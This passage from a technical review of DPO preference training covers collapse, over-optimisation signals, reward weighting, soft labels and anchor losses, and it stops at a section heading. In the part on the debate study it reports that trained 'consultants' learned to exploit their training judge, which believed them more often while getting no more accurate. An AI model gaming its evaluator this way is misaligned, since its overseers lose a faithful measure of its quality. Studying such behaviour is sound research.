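Two papers from 2026 report failures that look more like collapse. In *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, Tanna and Jindal (2026) trained models to answer medical exam questions in their own words. Each DPO pair used the correct answer as the chosen response and one of the three wrong options, picked at random, as the rejected response. Near step 400 of 2,000, the training loss fell to 0.066 for Phi-3-mini and 0.030 for Qwen2.5-7B, then rose to a plateau. They call this early reward hacking followed by mode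 collapse.

If every pair had those losses, the margins would be about 2.7 and 3.5. At their beta of 0.1, the ratio of the chosen to the rejected probability would have grown by factors of roughly $e^{27}$ and $e^{35}$. That is a large movement, but the test results are mixed:

| Model | Exact match: before training | SFT | DPO | Token F1: before training | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
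| Phi-3-mini | 0.560 | 0.680 | 0.600 | 0.070 | 0.145 | 0.143 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.565 | 0.775 | 0.630 | 0.126 | 0.134 | 0.099 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.405 | 0.570 | 0.640 | 0.070 | 0.124 | 0.113 |

Token F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference, from 0 to 1. Qwen's token F1 ended below its starting value, which is the clearest sign of damage. But Llama beat its SFT version on exact match, and all three DPO models beat the untrained ones. The exact-match scores are hard to interpret. A verbatim match has a token F1 of 1, so average F1 can't be lower than the share of verbatim matches. Here it is far lower, so the exact-match measure must also count some answers that aren't verbatim.

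Each DPO result comes from one run with LoRA, and Tanna and Jindal infer collapse from the loss curve without counting repetitive or constant outputs. The rejected answers really were wrong, so the case provides no evidence about label noise. It does show that a model trained with DPO can reach a nearly perfect training loss and still give worse answers than one trained with SFT.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, did see repetitive text. Their loss has no reference policy. With $a_w$ and $a_l$ for the average log-probability per token of the chosen and rejected responses, it pushes the ratio

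$$\frac{a_w - a_l}{|a_w + a_l|}$$

up to a target $\xi$, beyond which a pair has almost no further effect. (This ratio is not the margin used elsewhere.) They set the target from the spread of ratios in the untrained model. On one dataset for Llama 3 8B, a target above 95% of the starting ratios gave a win rate of 57.5%, after a correction for answer length. Raising the target above 99.9% of them cut the win rate to 19.2%, below the untrained model's 24.0%, and the outputs became repetitive.

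The lower target, 0.35, requires the rejected response's average log-probability to be about twice as negative as the chosen response's. The higher target, between 0.64 and 0.92, requires it to be between 4.6 and 24 times as negative. Most pairs start far from that, so training keeps widening the gap between the two log-probabilities in nearly all of them.

This fits the idea that demanding too much separation causes collapse, but Fan and colleagues do not report a repetition rate. They also changed the target rather than the labels, and standard DPO does have a reference policy. A high target is not always harmful. The same Llama model reached 47.1% with a target of 0.90 on pairs labelled by a weaker reward model, and Mistral 7B reached 33.2% with the higher of two targets and 29.3% with the lower.

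### Accuracy and loss are poor guides

Developers usually watch preference accuracy and loss because training software computes both automatically. Rafailov and colleagues compared these metrics with win rates and found little or no relationship for DPO and SLiC. They found a weak positive relationship for IPO, but only because larger models both ranked pairs better and wrote better summaries. The relationship disappeared among models of the same size.

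Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model is over-optimised, because a model can reach high accuracy with or without serious damage, depending on how it is trained. *Antislop* trained Gemma 3 12B to prefer some next tokens to others. Under DPO, the model degraded substantially once accuracy passed about 40%. With a loss that stops widening the gap between the tokens once the chosen one is far enough ahead, accuracy reached nearly 100% with minimal damage.

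The loss on held-out pairs is not a reliable way to detect over-optimisation, because it measures how well the model ranks existing responses, whereas over-optimisation affects the responses the model writes. When Barla and colleagues stopped DPO at the lowest evaluation loss, the resulting checkpoint was not the best one.

### Chosen log-probability and KL divergence

The log-probability of the chosen responses is more informative, but no single direction of change is always good. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rate against the fall in this log-probability and found another hump-shaped curve, with win rate improving as the log-probability began to fall and declining as it fell further.

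Shi and colleagues found the same in the 7-billion-parameter model and in Cohere's 35-billion-parameter Command R. They used a reward model to score answers to 433 prompts. Scores were best at intermediate values of the chosen log-probability, and a curve fitted the data with about 25% less error than a straight line. But a higher chosen log-probability was associated with better recall of facts on two question-answering tests, so the best stopping point may depend on what the model is for.

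Choosing a model by its chosen log-probability alone can also mean picking the worse one. *DeLoop* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, working as an agent, to prefer actions that break out of a loop over actions that repeat it. Plain DPO made the loop-breaking actions slightly less likely and the looping ones much less likely. Adding a supervised term made the loop-breaking actions more likely, but the share of loops rose from 6.1% to 27.0%.

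KL divergence measures drift on the model's own text, which measurements on the dataset's responses may miss. In Rafailov's runs it rose almost steadily, both while summaries improved and while they got worse, so no fixed value can be used as a warning threshold. It is most useful alongside a quality score, because if KL divergence keeps growing while quality is flat, the model is drifting without improving. Nguyen and colleagues avoided the decline by reducing the weight of pairs whose responses had lost much of their original probability. Their model then stopped drifting at a $d$ of about 5.5, but that value comes from one model and one task.

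### Entropy over the most likely tokens

Shi and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge. At each position, they take the model's ten most likely next tokens and compute the entropy

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

which is high when the probabilities are similar and low when one token dominates. During DPO and IPO it first rose and then fell, and the turning point often coincided with the peak in quality.

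An invented example with three tokens shows why the direction reverses. At first, the token from the chosen response is the most probable. As its probability falls, the three probabilities become more even, until another token dominates.

| Stage | Token from chosen response | Second token | Third token | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.16 |
| Middle | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.52 |
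| Late | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.57 |

The late stage resembles the squeezing that Ren and Sutherland observed.

Models trained with a hinge loss similar to SLiC's got worse in a different way. Their entropy kept rising while the total probability of the top ten tokens fell, so they sampled unlikely tokens more often. Shi and colleagues warn that this can make a model switch languages mid-answer. A developer therefore needs to track both entropy and the total probability of the top ten tokens.

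They suggest stopping when entropy falls below a threshold, but they don't test a threshold or count false alarms. Entropy also gives no advance warning, since it turns at the same time as quality. But it takes less compute than a full evaluation, so one can measure it every 50 steps and run the full evaluation only when it turns.

### Length, loops and broken formats

Large changes in output length are worth investigating, because in Yamamoto and Kawahara's short-story experiment, the run whose answers became far longer also produced many that a program could not parse. But stable length does not guarantee quality. Shi and colleagues found no significant correlation between output length and the log-probability of the chosen answers. Rafailov and colleagues found that length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models and in tightly constrained runs, but a length penalty did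 not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Repetition is easy to measure, for instance as the share of four-word sequences that have already occurred in the same output. The result has to be compared with a baseline, because DPO can also reduce repetition. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) applied DPO to three kinds of prompt that made a deployed model loop. Repetition rates fell from 13–30% to 0%, from 60% to 2% and from 45% to 0%, with 25 to 30 test cases for each kind.

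Format failures can be mistaken for wrong answers when only an accuracy score is reported. In *Breaking the Chain* (2026), results for Llama 3.1 8B after DPO varied unusually between seeds on two benchmarks. The researchers read the outputs and traced the variation mainly to answers that did not follow the required format. Reporting the parse rate separately from the accuracy of parsed answers would have shown this immediately.

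Only generated text shows these failures directly, and even then the test settings matter. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (2026) first reported that training had raised a small model's score on a programming test from 14.6% to 29.9%. The test had cut off outputs at 512 tokens, which hurt the original model more. With a limit of 1,024, the original scored 36.0% and the trained model 28.0%. (Scoring rules can also make a healthy model look collapsed.)

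### A monitoring procedure

Nobody seems to have tested these signals together as a stopping rule, but the evidence supports a routine like this:

1. Before training, set aside about 500 prompts, including some that require a strict format. Generate answers with the reference policy and record the mean length and the shares that loop, hit the token limit or fail to parse. Keep the sampling settings and a generous token limit fixed from then on.
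2. Save checkpoints often, especially early. With a small beta, save several in the first quarter of the first epoch, since the best one may be there.
3. About every 50 steps, compute the chosen and rejected log-probabilities separately on held-out pairs, along with the entropy and total probability of the top ten tokens. Treat a reversal in entropy, or a steady fall in total probability, as a reason to run step 4 immediately.
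4. At each saved checkpoint, generate answers to the 500 prompts. Recompute the measures from step 1, estimate the KL divergence from the same samples, and read a few dozen outputs, starting with the longest and shortest.
5. Have a judge compare the answers with the reference policy's, in random order, and count broken outputs as losses. On 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a one-point drop means little. A rise in broken outputs from 1% to 5% is clear evidence, but a rise from 1% to 2% calls for more samples.
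6. Stop when broken outputs clearly exceed the baseline, or when quality has fallen at two checkpoints in a row. Go back to the best earlier checkpoint and test it on new prompts, because the best of many noisy scores is usually partly luck.

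## What does weighting pairs by reward or advantage fix?

Monitoring can catch over-optimisation, but to prevent it developers have to change the training itself. One option is to use more information about each pair. DPO treats every label as certain, even when the chosen response was only slightly better. But reward models and AI judges often score both responses, and the difference between the two scores, called the reward gap, is a rough guide to how far to trust the label.

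### Four operations with one name

Papers use "weighting" for operations with quite different effects. A developer can multiply a pair's loss by a weight, replace its hard label with a soft label or a target margin, give the pair its own beta, or drop the pair. In the table, $h$ is again the margin without beta, and $\Delta r$ is the reward gap (the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's).

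| Operation | Loss for one pair | Value of $h$ that minimises it |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the loss by a weight $w$ | $-w\log\sigma(\beta h)$ | Infinite |
| Use a soft label $p$ | $-p\log\sigma(\beta h)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta h)$ | $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ |
| Set a target margin | $(\Delta r-\beta h)^2$ | $\Delta r/\beta$ |
| Give the pair its own beta | $-\log\sigma(\beta_i h)$ | Infinite |
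| Drop the pair | 0 | None |

A common soft label is $p = \sigma(g\,\Delta r)$, where $g$ sets how strongly the label responds to the reward gap. The optimum is then $h = g\,\Delta r/\beta$.

A weight leaves the optimum of an isolated pair at infinity, because multiplying a loss by a positive constant does not move its lowest point. Only the speed changes. In the earlier gradient-descent calculation for a single pair, a weight of $w$ has the same effect as multiplying the training time by $w$:

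$$m + e^m = 1 + w\beta^2 t.$$

Late in training, a weight of 0.1 leaves the margin about 2.3 lower than it would otherwise be, but the margin still grows.

Weights do move the optimum when the data contain both labels. Suppose one copy of a pair has A as the chosen response, with weight $w_1$, and another copy has B, with weight $w_2$. The two pushes balance when $w_1\,\sigma(-\beta h) = w_2\,\sigma(\beta h)$, so

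$$h = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{w_1}{w_2}.$$

The same thing happens when a model cannot tell correct pairs from flipped ones. On summaries with 20% of labels flipped, Qu and colleagues' method learned average weights of 0.72 for correct pairs and 0.33 for flipped ones. These weights would raise the balance point of the margin from 1.39 to about 2.17. Good weights make the model more confident in the right order, but they also loosen the limit that wrong labels put on the margin.

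He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove in *SP2DPO* that no set of fixed weights can reproduce the effect of changing beta for each pair. The push on $h$ is $\beta_i\,\sigma(-\beta_i h)$, so beta affects both its size and how quickly it fades as $h$ grows, whereas a weight affects only its size.

Researchers disagree about whether a large or a small beta is more cautious. He et al. give a large beta to the pairs they want to enforce most strongly, while Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, describes a large beta as the conservative choice. Both descriptions can be right at different stages of training, because a large beta separates the two responses faster at first but a small one eventually separates them further. With hard labels and $w = 1$, the formula above gives an $h$ of 6.3 at time 100 for a beta of 0.5, but only 2.4 for a beta of 0.05. By time 10,000, $h$ is 16 for the larger beta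 and 63 for the smaller.

### A near-tie with the wrong label

Suppose an AI judge scores response A at 0.55 and response B at 0.50, so A becomes the chosen response even though B is slightly better. Let beta be 0.5 and $g$ be 7. The table gives the push on $h$, which is the rate at which the loss falls as $h$ increases.

| Treatment of the pair | Push at $h=0$ | Push at $h=10$ | Where $h$ settles |
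|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.250 | 0.003 | Nowhere |
| Weight of 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.0003 | Nowhere |
| Beta cut to 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.019 | Nowhere |
| Soft label of 0.587 | 0.043 | −0.203 | 0.7 |
| Pair dropped | 0 | 0 | No target |

At an $h$ of 0.7, A's probability relative to B's has doubled. Training on the soft label still favours the wrong order, but it stops increasing $h$ at 0.7 and lowers it again if it overshoots. If the scores came from a second, better judge that put B ahead by 0.05, the soft label for A would be 0.413 and $h$ would settle at −0.7, which corrects the mistake.

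Soft labels mainly restrain training on pairs with nearly equal rewards, because a finite target can still be large. With the same settings, a reward gap of 1 gives a target of 14, at which the ratio of the two probabilities has grown by a factor of 1.2 million. Many reward models have no fixed range, and a gap of 5 with $g = 1$ and a beta of 0.1 gives a target of 50. The soft label is then 0.993, so training may well end before the result differs noticeably from plain DPO.

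They also do not constrain the overall level of the probabilities. With a beta of 0.1, a reward gap of 0.46 gives a target of 4.6. Both trained policies in the earlier three-response example reach that target, including the one that made both labelled responses unlikely.

### Weighting single responses by advantage

Weighting can fix the level if it applies to single responses instead of pairs. The argument starts from the best policy for the KL-regularised objective, which multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Let $V(x)$ be the average reward of the reference policy's responses to prompt $x$, and let the advantage be $A(x,y) = r(x,y) - V(x)$. Since $V(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, subtracting it changes only the normalising constant:

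$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_A(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{A(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Now fit the trained policy to this target by minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. The part that depends on $\pi_\theta$ is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = -\frac{1}{Z_A(x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[e^{A(x,y)/\beta}\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big].$$

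Advantage-weighted regression applies the ordinary supervised loss to responses sampled from the reference policy and weights each response in proportion to $e^{A/\beta}$.

Suppose the reference policy gives equal probability to three responses, with advantages of 0.2, 0 and −0.2. At a beta of 0.1, the weights are 7.4, 1 and 0.14, and the best policy gives the responses probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. At a beta of 1, it gives them 40%, 33% and 27%. Beta therefore determines which policy training leads to, unlike in DPO. Moving probability to text outside the sample also raises the loss. If the policy gave half its probability to other text, the log-probability of each of the three responses would fall by 0.69.

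However, the method learns less from bad responses, because it only imitates them less than the others and never directly lowers their probability. It is also sensitive to scoring errors, since overrating a response by $\delta$ multiplies its weight by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.3 makes the weight about 20 times too large, so if the reward model overrates one odd kind of answer, the policy can imitate mainly that kind.

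*Leftover Lunch* (2023) applied a relative of this method, A-LoL, to language models. A-LoL treats a whole response as one action, so each response needs only one reward. Training begins with SFT, and the resulting model becomes the reference policy. A-LoL then estimates the reward that policy would earn on each training prompt and keeps only the responses whose reward exceeds the estimate. It multiplies the supervised loss on each of these by the advantage and by an importance weight, $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

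The importance weight comes from a policy gradient computed on old data:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[A] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\,A(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big].$$

A-LoL weights responses in proportion to their advantage rather than exponentially, so one overrated response does less damage. With a beta of 0.1, advantage-weighted regression gives a response with an advantage of 0.4 more than seven times the weight of one with 0.2. A-LoL gives it twice the weight, if the importance weights are equal. Discarding responses with negative advantages also avoids the downward push that causes squeezing. But A-LoL's gradient contains no KL penalty. For a prompt with several good responses, the expected advantage is highest when the best one gets all the probability, so something else has to preserve variety.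 Models trained with A-LoL had a higher average reward than their reference policies.

### Soft labels in a debate experiment

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, compared soft labels with hard ones. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to debate questions about short stories. Two copies of the model argued for different answers over two turns, and the judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, could read only the passages they quoted from the story. The judge gave a probability for each side, and hard labels would have discarded most of that information.

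The researchers collected pairs using what they call branching rollouts. At each of its turns, the debater in training wrote two speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. Two turns produced four complete debates and three preference pairs. A second-turn speech's score was the judge's final confidence in its side, and a first-turn speech's score was the average of that confidence across the two debates that followed it. If one opening led to confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, and its rival to 0.5 and 0.3, their scores would be 0.7 and 0.4. The researchers set $g$ to 7 and beta to 0.5, so the soft label would be $\sigma(2.1) = 0.89$ and the target for $h$ would be 4.2.

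The researchers tried three ways of turning the judge's confidence into a reward, each for one round of training. All three produced better debaters than hard-label DPO. A model trained on the log-odds of the confidence won 71% of its debates against the hard-label model, and one trained on the logarithm won 67%. Using the confidence itself worked best, beating those two models in 58% and 59% of debates, so the researchers kept it. The choice matters because log-odds magnify differences near 0 and 1, so that a rise in confidence from 0.90 to 0.99 counts about as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.92.

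This is good evidence that soft labels help when a judge's confidence is informative, but not that they prevent collapse. The same judge supplied the training scores and decided the winners, so part of the gain may come from fitting that judge more closely. The loss also included a small SFT term, and it is unclear from the paper whether the hard-label run had it too. The researchers also did not count malformed or looping speeches under the different losses.

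NVIDIA introduced almost the same loss at about the same time in its 2024 report on Nemotron-4 340B, calling it reward-aware preference optimization. According to Arnesen and colleagues, NVIDIA's general formula allows any measure of distance between the policy's preferences and the reward model's, but in practice NVIDIA used the KL divergence. The KL version differs from the soft-label loss only by the entropy of the target, which does not depend on the policy, so the two losses have the same gradient.

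### Reward distillation

Using squared distance instead gives the method that Fisch and colleagues call reward distillation. It first trains a reward model on the preference pairs, then trains the policy with the loss $(\Delta r - \beta h)^2$. The target for $h$ is $\Delta r/\beta$, the same as for a soft label with $g = 1$. The gradient of the squared loss with respect to $h$ grows as the policy gets further from this target, whereas the soft-label gradient never exceeds $\beta$ in magnitude.

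Every target comes from one score per response, so the targets are always consistent. If B scores 1 above A and C scores 1 above B, then C must score 2 above A. This prevents the problem in IPO where an extra label in favour of C shrank C's lead over A.

Distillation needs no labels once the reward model exists, so developers can use any two responses to a prompt. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the pairs cover every possible response and the reward is correct, the loss leads to the best policy for the original KL-regularised objective. Real data fall far short of that coverage. A second proof, for a single pair, is closer to practice. When the chosen response's probability is held fixed, the best probability for the rejected response is no longer zero. This protection is limited, because if the chosen response becomes a thousand times less likely, the best probability for the rejected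 one falls by the same factor.

The benefit on ordinary data was small. On Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, distillation won 65.6% of comparisons with the SFT model and DPO won 64.2%. In direct comparisons between the distilled and DPO models, each won 48.2%. A finite target evidently improves answers little when DPO, with a well-chosen beta, is not failing.

### Should large or small gaps count for more?

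Soft labels push the model only weakly towards the preferred response when two responses are nearly tied. This seems sensible if near-ties have the least reliable labels, but recent tests have given conflicting results on whether it is the right policy.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that pairs with small score gaps are bad for DPO. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap between the scores that language models had given the two responses, and trained on 5,000 pairs from each. Groups with larger gaps produced better models. Their method, MixDPO, runs DPO on the pairs with larger gaps, from largest to smallest, and then ordinary SFT on the chosen responses from the rest. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction-following in which a judge compares answers with GPT-4 Turbo's.

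| Training | Pairs moved from DPO to SFT | Win rate, corrected for length | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| Plain DPO | 0 | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| MixDPO, gaps below 0.5 | 7,387 | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| MixDPO, gaps below 1 | 18,653 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| MixDPO, gaps below 1.5 | 30,653 | 3.8% | 2.6% |

The gain depends heavily on the threshold, and removing more small-gap pairs from DPO does not always increase it. The highest threshold removed about half the pairs, and the raw win rate fell below that of the model before preference training. Even at the best threshold, MixDPO scored 16.6% on Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, compared with 20.4% for plain DPO.

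Rho's method, MADPO, has the opposite aim. It trains a reward model on the pairs, then gives more weight to small gaps and less to large ones:

$$w = \frac{\sigma(c\,\Delta r)}{\sigma(\Delta r)}\ \text{ if } \Delta r > -\tau, \qquad w = 1 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Here $\tau$ is the threshold for a large gap, and $c$ is above 1 for gaps smaller than $\tau$ and below 1 for larger ones. Rho trained Qwen2.5 7B with LoRA on Reddit summaries, and an AI judge compared the results. MADPO's net win rate (its share of wins minus its share of losses) was 31 to 35 percentage points against DPO, and 2 to 11 points against β-DPO, which sets one beta per batch from the policy's own margins. Most of the benefit came from the increase for small gaps. With only that increase, the model's net win rate against the untrained model was 80 to 83 points, compared with 48 to 52 with only the reduction for large gaps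 and 42 to 45 with plain DPO.

The formula may explain how this is compatible with MixDPO. In MADPO the reward gap is negative when the reward model disagrees with the human label. With $c = 4$, the largest value in one of Rho's tests, a pair on which the reward model agrees with the label by 0.5 gets a weight of 1.4, and no agreed pair can get more than 1.42. If the reward model disagrees by 1, the weight is only 0.07. "Amplifying small gaps" therefore only modestly increases the weight of pairs whose labels look right, but nearly removes those whose labels look mildly wrong. MADPO may succeed largely because it filters out noise, although Rho does not report how many pairs fell into each group.

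MixDPO has no such filter because its scores also determined the labels, so the gap is never negative. A small gap means only that the scorer barely distinguished the responses. In Rho's data, people supplied the labels and the reward model drew on nearly 98,000 of their judgements, so even a small gap could come with useful evidence about which label to trust.

(Rho also proves that MADPO has a finite target, $c\,\Delta r/\beta$. But the proof averages over both possible labels for each pair, which makes it another case of the contradictory copies above. A pair that appears once, with one label, still has its optimum at infinity.)

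A reward gap also differs from a difference in wording. Two equally good answers can share almost no wording, while a single wrong digit can ruin a solution that otherwise matches the correct one. Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026), in *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, deliberately chose rejected solutions that were nearly right. They used an automatic checker to rate errors in the logic, the steps and the final answer, then used the ratings to select and weight about 10,000 pairs. Starting from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model after SFT, they compared this method with DPO on randomly chosen pairs.

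| Training | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 65.2% | 76.3% |
| DPO, random pairs with equal weights | 64.1% | 77.1% |
| DPO, selected pairs with weights | 67.1% | 80.1% |

Selecting the pairs probably accounts for most of the three-point gain in accuracy on GSM8K. Lu and colleagues divide each raw weight by the batch average, then move it 70% of the way towards 1, so a pair with twice the average raw weight ends up at 1.3 and no pair can fall below 0.7. Differences of that size seem unlikely to explain the gain, but the effects of selection and weighting can't be separated without a run that used the selected pairs with equal weights. The result does suggest that pairs with similar responses can be useful when there is strong evidence that one response is wrong. In the earlier refusal experiment, by contrast, most pairs contained two acceptable refusals.

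In SP2DPO, He and colleagues tested another way of favouring clear preferences. Language models give each pair two scores from 0 to 1, one for the size of the difference between the responses and one for confidence in the label. The product of these scores sets the pair's beta, from 0.03 for a product of 0 to 0.3 for a product of 1. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback.

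| Model | DPO, best of three betas | SP2DPO, default ratings | SP2DPO, best ratings | Random betas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 7.45% | 6.82% | 7.55% | 6.02% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41.08% | 41.02% | 42.15% | 39.35% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.57% | – | 31.23% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.80% | 34.19% | 34.19% | 32.02% |

The ratings carried some information, since they did better than random betas. But the default version, which combines three language models and three prompts, trailed tuned DPO on every model for which He and colleagues report it. The best version beat tuned DPO on two of four models, but they picked it by its test score from at least nine sets of ratings, while DPO was tuned over only three settings. Per-pair betas look like a way to save some tuning, but the work of rating 60,000 pairs may cancel out that saving.

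### When the scores share the labels' errors

All these methods depend on where the scores come from. A reward model trained on noisy labels can still help if the errors are random. In the earlier example, eight labels in ten favoured the concise answer over the wordy one. Suppose the other two were random errors. A reward model that learns only the general preference gives the concise answer a lead of 1.39 in all ten pairs. A soft label with $g = 1$ then gives the concise answer an 80% chance of being preferred in every pair, so memorising which pairs were mislabelled no longer lowers the policy's loss. This works only if the reward model has not memorised the errors itself.

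Weighting pairs by reward does not remove a judge's consistent errors. Suppose a judge adds 2 points to the longer of two answers, and the shorter one is better by 0.5. The longer answer then leads by 1.5 and its soft label is 0.82, so at a beta of 0.1 the target for $h$ is 15 in the wrong direction. For an unbiased near-tie with a gap of 0.2, the target is only 2. A method that weights pairs in proportion to the gap would give the biased pair 7.5 times the weight of the unbiased one. Favouring large gaps can therefore concentrate training on the judge's worst mistakes.

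Fisch and colleagues came closest to testing this. They relabelled a set of summary pairs with a single reward model, treating its labels as correct, and chose training sets in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. They trained new reward models on these skewed sets and distilled them into policies. Distillation beat both DPO and IPO when the longer summary won at most half the time, and also when it won more than 60% of the time, even though the reward model was trained on the same skewed data as the policy.

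That is encouraging, but every label in the experiment was correct by the standard the researchers used for testing. The bias came from which pairs they selected, so the reward model could still learn something true from each pair. If a judge is wrong about long answers, the reward model can't learn the truth about them from its labels.

When shorter summaries were preferred more often in the training data, an ensemble of reward models gave the best results. Fisch and colleagues trained five reward models on subsets with different length biases. On each batch, the policy was trained to match whichever model was closest to its own implicit rewards, with an added penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The policy often matched a reward model whose length bias was opposite to that of the policy's training data. Building this ensemble required knowing in advance that length was the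 problem. An ensemble of different checkpoints of one reward model gave no gain.

Rho's stress test used wrong labels, made by flipping 30% of the pairs. The flipped pairs all came from those with large reward gaps, so the reward model's scores strongly contradicted their new labels. MADPO gives these pairs a weight of 1, the same as plain DPO. The cap kept the gradients about as stable as DPO's, whereas without it they grew by orders of magnitude. But Rho measured only the size of the gradients, and a model can learn wrong labels even when its gradients are stable.

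In the debate study, the policy learned to exploit the scorer in one case. Arnesen and colleagues used the same soft-label method to train "consultants", which argue for one answer without an opponent and are assigned the wrong answer half the time. Training raised the share of cases in which the judge believed the consultant from 36% to about 50%, but the judge became no better at finding the right answer. Win rates under the training judge and under an untrained GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, so much of what the consultants had learned worked only on the training judge. The consultants also became repetitive, and in the final model 98% of the material quoted in a consultant's second speech had already appeared in its first.

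## What does a supervised anchor term protect?

Soft labels and weights still let both responses in a pair become unlikely. An anchor term addresses this directly by adding a supervised loss on the chosen response. In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe two methods from the same period as DPO, SLiC-HF and RRHF, that combined a ranking loss with a supervised one.

### How the anchor changes each step

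The combined loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the anchor. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a common version that divides the anchor by the length of the response, so that long responses do not dominate.

Let $u = \beta\,\sigma(-m)$ be the strength of DPO's push on a pair with margin $m$, and let $g_w$ and $g_l$ again be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A training step then moves the weights along

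$$(u + \lambda)\,g_w - u\,g_l.$$

Beta affects only $u$, which is the size of the DPO step. The anchor changes the direction. To a first approximation, and up to the learning rate,

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) = (u+\lambda)\|g_w\|^2 - u\,g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) = (u+\lambda)\,g_w \cdot g_l - u\|g_l\|^2.$$

In the earlier case, $g_w$ has length 2, $g_l$ has length 3 and the cosine between them is 0.8, so plain DPO lowers the probability of both responses. The table shows how anchors of different strengths affect the same pair.

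| Lambda | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8u | −4.2u | +3.4u |
| 0.5u | +1.2u | −1.8u | +3.0u |
| 2u | +7.2u | +5.4u | +1.8u |
| 5u | +19.2u | +19.8u | −0.6u |

A modest anchor fixes the problem, but a strong one also raises the probability of the rejected response, because the two responses have so much in common. A very strong anchor narrows the gap that DPO is meant to widen. A fixed $\lambda$ also becomes relatively stronger during training, because $u$ shrinks as the margin grows.

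### Closing the escape route

The anchor term gives different losses to policies that have the same loss under DPO alone. Here are the three policies from the original three-response example, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$.

| Policy | Chosen | Rejected | Other | DPO loss | Loss with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.814 |
| Both responses fall | 0.03 | 0.0002 | 0.9698 | 0.489 | 0.840 |
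| Chosen response rises | 0.4967 | 0.0033 | 0.50 | 0.489 | 0.559 |

With the anchor term, a model that drives the probabilities of both responses towards zero ends up with a higher loss than it started with. The anchor term goes to infinity as the chosen response's probability goes to zero, while the DPO loss can fall by at most 0.693, its starting value. This holds for any positive $\lambda$, but a small one protects only against extreme cases. Each tenfold fall in the chosen response's probability adds $2.3\lambda$ to the loss, so at a $\lambda$ of 0.001 the model can make the response a thousand times less likely and add only 0.007.

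*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example with three responses. The data contain one label, that $a$ beats $b$, and the third response, $c$, is the worst. DPO's solutions include a policy that answers with $c$ half the time. With the anchor, the only solution is to answer with $a$ every time.

The anchored optimum is also extreme, because it gives zero probability to "other", which includes every good answer that isn't in the data. Ordinary SFT has the same optimum on a dataset with one response per prompt, and developers avoid reaching it by stopping training early. Training with the anchor therefore still has to stop early.

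DPO-Positive, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed in *Smaug* (2024), avoids the pull towards certainty. It puts a penalty inside the sigmoid that acts only when the chosen response is less likely than under the reference policy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log\sigma\Big(m - \beta\lambda\,\max\Big(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\Big)\Big).$$

With a $\lambda$ of 5, the policy that makes both responses less likely has a loss of 1.10, well above the starting value. But the model can still offset the penalty by making the rejected response even less likely. If the chosen response's probability stays at 0.03 and the rejected one's falls to $10^{-12}$, the loss is only 0.26. DPO-Positive increases the loss for displacement, whereas a separate anchor term limits how far the chosen response's probability can fall.

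### Large gains in mathematics, small ones in chat

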